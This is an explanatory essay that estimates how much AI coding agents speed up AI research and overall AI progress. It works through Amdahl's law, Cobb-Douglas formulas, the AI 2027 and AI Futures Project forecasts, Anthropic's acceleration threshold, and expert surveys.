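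The five interviewees were slightly more pessimistic. Their range of 2 to 20 times corresponds to values of σ from 0.5 to about 0.93. The comparison is rough, because they were guessing about AI capabilities as a whole and the formula describes improvements in methods.

Davidson also argues that large experiments can't be as essential as Whitfill and Wu's second version implies. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. If such experiments were the bottleneck, methods should have improved more slowly, but they didn't. This is a good argument against a σ of zero but a weaker one against values such as 0.7, because companies were hiring quickly then and the extra researchers may have made up for the drop in large experiments.

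The exact value of σ hardly matters for gains as large as those from today's coding agents. Kwa's central estimate was that agents make Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, that would speed up research by a factor of 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 1.6 if it is 1. The disagreement over σ becomes important only if AI multiplies research labor much further.

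Companies have been buying more computing power while their researchers become more productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outsiders have come to examining this from inside a company. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This is some evidence against an imminent compute limit, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

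The growth in computing power also makes it harder to tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more machines to run their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of about 80% to less than half.

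## Estimates of how much faster AI progress becomes

METR and Tadepalli tried to explain an acceleration at Anthropic that had already happened. Since early 2025, forecasters have tried to predict such effects, starting from a speed-up in coding. The calculation has three steps: faster coding makes researchers more productive, more productive researchers improve AI methods faster, and better methods make AI systems more capable sooner.

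Overall AI progress speeds up less than R&D does, because coding agents do little to speed up the growth in training compute. If half of progress comes from better methods and half from more compute, and methods improve five times as fast, overall progress becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3 times as fast. An R&D speed-up of 5 and an AI progress speed-up of 3 can therefore describe the same forecast.

### AI 2027's fivefold speed-up

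In the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. They therefore assumed that coding would be about 100 times as fast.

Their estimate exceeds the twofold speedup that Amdahl's law allows for someone who codes half the time. It is higher because they asked what a company could do with almost unlimited engineering and the same chips, rather than how many hours the extra engineering would save. They listed four gains and one loss.

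| Effect | What would change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The most important team can use most of the company's chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams find cheaper versions of their tests, and do more research that needs little compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Agents look for bugs before each run, watch it, stop it early and keep the chips busy | 1.2 to 2 |
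| Fancier experiments | Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one system share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first effect is the largest and the least obvious. Suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. That gain wouldn't justify taking chips from the other teams. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might go about five times as fast. The company could then move its chips to whichever project mattered most that week.

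Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives about 5.8, which matches the result of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Multiplying the low ends gives 1.9, and multiplying the high ends gives 18. The simulation's 90% interval is narrower, from 3.4 to 10, because a low value for one effect can offset a high value for another. But the errors could easily go in the same direction, since most of the gains depend on how well engineering can make up for a shortage of chips.

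Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered some things the list leaves out. A superhuman coder could build better training environments for new models, and would probably help somewhat with choosing experiments. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected. They settled on 5 and called it a guess.

Some evidence suggests that multiplying separate gains like this gives too high an answer. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for an AI that matches the best human researchers at everything, they got a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. They used 25 instead, based mainly on surveys. Similarly, in the Forethought interviews, the five researchers' answers about particular gains multiply to an average of 14, but their direct answers about the overall pace average about 5. Part of this gap is probably because the direct question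 covered AI progress as a whole, including growth in training compute.

In this forecast, making an AI as good as the best researchers at everything else raises the speedup from 5x to 25x, the same fivefold increase that came from perfecting the coding.

### From engineering to progress with three numbers

A superhuman coder would be far better than the agents companies had in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a simpler calculation that year for more modest improvements:

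labor speed-up = (engineering speed-up)^0.7

R&D speed-up = (labor speed-up)^0.6

AI progress speed-up = p × (R&D speed-up) + (1 − p)

The first two lines use the Cobb-Douglas formula. The 0.7 is the weight of engineering within research labor, and the 0.6 is the weight of labor compared with computing power. In the last line, p is the share of AI progress that comes from R&D rather than from more training compute. Greenblatt thought p was at most 65% and more likely about 55%.

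If engineering becomes twice as fast, labor as a whole becomes 2^0.7 = 1.62 times as productive. R&D then goes 1.62^0.6 = 1.34 times as fast. With p at 65%, AI progress goes 0.65 × 1.34 + 0.35 = 1.22 times as fast.

| Engineering speed-up | Labor speed-up | R&D speed-up | AI progress speed-up (p = 65%) | AI progress speed-up (p = 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

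Greenblatt published figures of 1.2 and 1.5, which use the higher value of p. Greenblatt described them as somewhat charitable, meaning the inputs were chosen to favor a large effect.

The weight of 0.7 is probably the most generous of these inputs, because it's near the top of the 45% to 75% range for the share of hours spent on engineering in the broad sense. The next table keeps the 0.6 and the 65% and changes only this weight.

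| Weight of engineering | R&D, engineering 2 times as fast | AI progress, engineering 2 times as fast | R&D, engineering 4 times as fast | AI progress, engineering 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.18 |

With a weight of one half, a fourfold speed-up in engineering raises the pace of AI progress by about a third instead of a half. This would still be a big change for an industry, but it is probably much less than people would expect if they heard only that engineers were working four times as fast.

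The formula works only for moderate speed-ups, because at very large ones the company would run short of scientists' time. For a 60-fold engineering speed-up, it gives an R&D speed-up of about 5.5, but Greenblatt expected more like 3.5 from the engineering alone. The 5.5 is close to AI 2027's figure, though this isn't strong confirmation of either number, since both come from similar reasoning.

The formula also needs one speed-up for all engineering, which is hard to find. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, describes Greenblatt's attempts to have agents complete large projects with little help. On two software projects that would take people years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, where people had already optimized the starting point, they made a few days to a little over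 a week of progress.

The agents did well on the software because they could write tests and keep changing the program until it passed. Bad decisions did little harm because the tests exposed them. Some AI research work is also easy to check, such as writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification or building a well-defined internal tool. But most machine learning research takes a lot of resources to check, or needs judgment to set up and interpret. Greenblatt therefore expected superb performance on easily checked engineering to bring only a moderate speed-up before something else limited a company's progress.

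Greenblatt still roughly doubled his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028, from about 15% to slightly under 30%. The agents' success was evidence that AI in general was improving faster than expected, even if these tasks weren't the ones holding research back.

### Why the AI 2027 forecasters changed their minds

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced their earlier forecasts with a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research judgment as separate skills. More coding labor lets a company implement experiments faster, until it runs short of compute to run them. With better judgment, the company learns more from each experiment, and so more from the same amount of compute.

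The model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters estimate when it will arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. They adjust the trend for changes in compute, staff and help from AI.

The second stage ends when AI judgment is as good as the best human researcher's. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up R&D, how good AI judgment already is when coding is automated, and how fast that judgment improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research.

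Coding matters less at each successive stage, because a company that can already write any program instantly gains nothing from writing it faster. The fastest scenarios come from a loop in which better judgment produces AI with even better judgment. If only judgment improves, this loop slows down under Lifland's median estimates, with each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of R&D taking about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

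The new model also put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model did. With median estimates, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the trend in task length continued. The new one predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the larger difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
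|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how AI's task length grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The first change directly affects the argument from coding. Improvements get harder to find as a field advances, so if AI permanently doubles research productivity, methods improve faster at first, but the speedup partly wears off. In the old model, methods kept improving twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI systems that were only part of the way to a superhuman coder. About half of that second error came from a bug and half from optimistic interpolation between the present and the superhuman coder.

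Most of the delay therefore came from better modeling rather than from disappointing AI systems. It's reassuring that the forecasters found and published these mistakes, but the mistakes also show how much such forecasts depend on choices that few readers would notice, such as the shape of the curve between two guessed points, which can move the result by a year.

The forecasts moved again in 2026, this time earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The reasons it lists include a new version of METR's measurements, results from newer models and a higher estimate of the current pace of progress.

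That summer the group began to rely mainly on a different measure. METR's task lengths had an awkward problem, which was that nobody knew what length would correspond to replacing all the coders, or whether any finite length would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts instead from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

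months until coding is automated = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. With these estimates, reaching the final uplift would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which would be in the spring of 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which is uncertain. The inputs to Kokotajlo's estimate included Anthropic's staff survey, which gave an average uplift of 4, and a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its own result too low because of who took part. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives 13 months and an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months.

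Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output implied an even higher coding speed-up, about 8x, or 4.4x after correcting for the wordiness of the code. Kwa's figure measures lines of code per hour, while Kokotajlo's is meant to reflect how useful AI's help is, so both could be right. But the gap is wide enough that better data could move these forecasts by a year.

The update also found that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. AI's effect on the pace of research had fallen much further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than they had assumed. So far, AI 2027 has predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than how much they would speed up research.

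Kokotajlo took some comfort that forecasts based on coding uplift, task length and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down.

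### What Anthropic says about its own pace

Anthropic has to estimate its acceleration because its safety policy sets a threshold for it. The company reaches the threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring people or buying chips.

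In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Technical staff had estimated their own productivity gain at about four times on average, and Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast. Kwa quotes the company as saying that AI's effect is "well short of" a sustained doubling.

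This seems to conflict with Kwa's simplest estimate, that researchers at Anthropic get 2.8 times as much done as they would without AI. But researchers are only one input. By spring 2026 Greenblatt had revised the exponents, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the new version:

R&D speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

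AI progress speed-up = ⅔ × (R&D speed-up) + ⅓

Holding experiment compute constant isolates the effect of AI. An uplift of 2.8 then gives an R&D speed-up of about 1.8 and an AI progress speed-up of about 1.5, so Kwa and Anthropic can both be right.

Greenblatt was unsure about the exponent and considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table starts from Kwa's unrounded uplift of 2.83.

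| Exponent on labor | R&D speed-up | AI progress speed-up | Uplift needed to double R&D | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 10.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The last two columns differ because training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so R&D has to go 2.5 times as fast before AI progress as a whole goes twice as fast. Kwa compares Anthropic's threshold with a doubling of R&D speed, which requires an uplift of about 3.5. In July 2026, he guessed that this could happen within the next year or so. The system card mostly refers to the pace of AI progress, which would put the threshold at an uplift of 5.3.

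Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a much larger uplift, about 40-fold, or roughly ten times what it had observed. Under Greenblatt's second formula, this implies an exponent of about 0.25, so a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt was very skeptical of the estimate, because with an exponent of 0.55 a 40-fold uplift would make AI progress more than five times as fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt reads it, doubling progress would take about an eightfold uplift.

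Anthropic didn't publish its calculation, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The company may have meant a doubling that lasts. It mentions that returns to research effort diminish over time, while Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at a given moment, before improvements get harder to find.

Another possibility is that the survey doesn't measure the quantity the formula uses. Greenblatt defines an uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less, because some work has to happen in sequence. Staff who answered "four times" could have meant either of these, or that they were four times as fast at the tasks they did last week.

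Greenblatt guessed that the present uplift at Anthropic was only about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. With the revised formulas, 1.55 gives an R&D speed-up of 1.27 and an AI progress speed-up of 1.18, while the survey's figure gives 2.1 and 1.8. The disagreement over present uplift therefore matters about as much as the disagreement over the exponent, and it should be easier to resolve. Greenblatt suggests careful interviews with employees who understand the definitions, preferably conducted by an outside group.

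Anthropic also checked whether its models' abilities were improving faster than before. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. By this measure, the rate with Mythos Preview had increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company placed the start of the new trend.

Anthropic's most important reason for not crediting AI was that the people responsible for the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. The company acknowledged that this was the evidence it could support least in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It had also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions alone. In each case, the model had made a real contribution, but it was smaller than people first thought, or the model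 had carried out a person's idea.

Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that any help would have come from older models, so the faster improvement couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would do. As Greenblatt pointed out, if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

The increase may not be real. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. If AI makes progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, an index like this could hardly detect it, because the effect is smaller than the difference between the results Anthropic got by starting the new trend at different models.

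Anthropic's assessment was the same in July 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Even METR's October estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with a modest speed-up. If progress were 1.5 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

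Kwa finds the situation alarming even if Anthropic is right about the threshold. Because the threshold excludes growth in computing power, total progress could speed up a lot before AI's contribution counts as a doubling. If experiment compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, R&D would be 2 × 8^0.45 = 5.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. Leaving out chips makes sense for a policy meant to detect AI speeding up its own development, but people who have to keep up with new AI systems will experience the total speedup.

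### How far expert opinion differs

In a pilot survey that METR published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups about a much larger acceleration. Eight participants had experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

The survey's respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would improve as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured improvement in effective compute, which is how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. This measure covers both better methods and more computing power, so the question was whether AI progress as a whole would become three times as fast.

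| Assumption | Median of AI experts | Median of superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration much more likely if AI could do month-long research projects, while the experts' median forecast hardly changed. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would not have changed either group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

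These numbers look much more cautious than AI 2027, but the survey's deadline may explain part of the difference. Greenblatt calculated that a fivefold R&D speed-up would make AI progress about 3.6 times as fast, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder would pass the survey's threshold without any improvement in research judgment. However, the survey question required two years of growth before 2029, and AI that became good enough in late 2027 would have little time to produce it. Someone could therefore answer 20% and still expect a threefold acceleration in the 2030s. With so few participants, one or two different answers could also have changed a median substantially.

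The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the same subject in July 2025. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofit groups. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that they often talked past each other because they imagined automation in different ways. The report describes four:

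- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research. The boost starts at perhaps 20%, then rises to 10 times, 100 times and beyond as each improvement makes the next one easier.
- In a fizzle, AI also does more and more of the research, but each improvement takes so much more effort than the last that progress levels off early.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI takes over coding and running experiments but not, for example, inventing new research programs. The work that remains for people limits the overall pace.
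- In an expanding pie, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may become very fast, but people stay central to it.

The present estimates don't show which of these is right. An AI progress speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 is what you would expect either at the start of an explosion or if engineering were about to run into a limit. Greenblatt's fixed exponents don't settle the question either, because they describe how much a given uplift helps today, not whether AI will take over the rest of the job.

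Toner and colleagues found no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. For example, AI agents struggled at the time to use a mouse and keyboard. A skeptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting rapid progress could blame poor software that companies would soon fix.

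This seems right about the distant future but too pessimistic about the next few years. The four pictures differ on what happens once coding is almost fully automated. The speed-up keeps growing in an explosion but stops growing under Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues themselves recommend tracking how fast training methods improve. Some companies have begun to measure this through compute efficiency, but they rarely publish the results.
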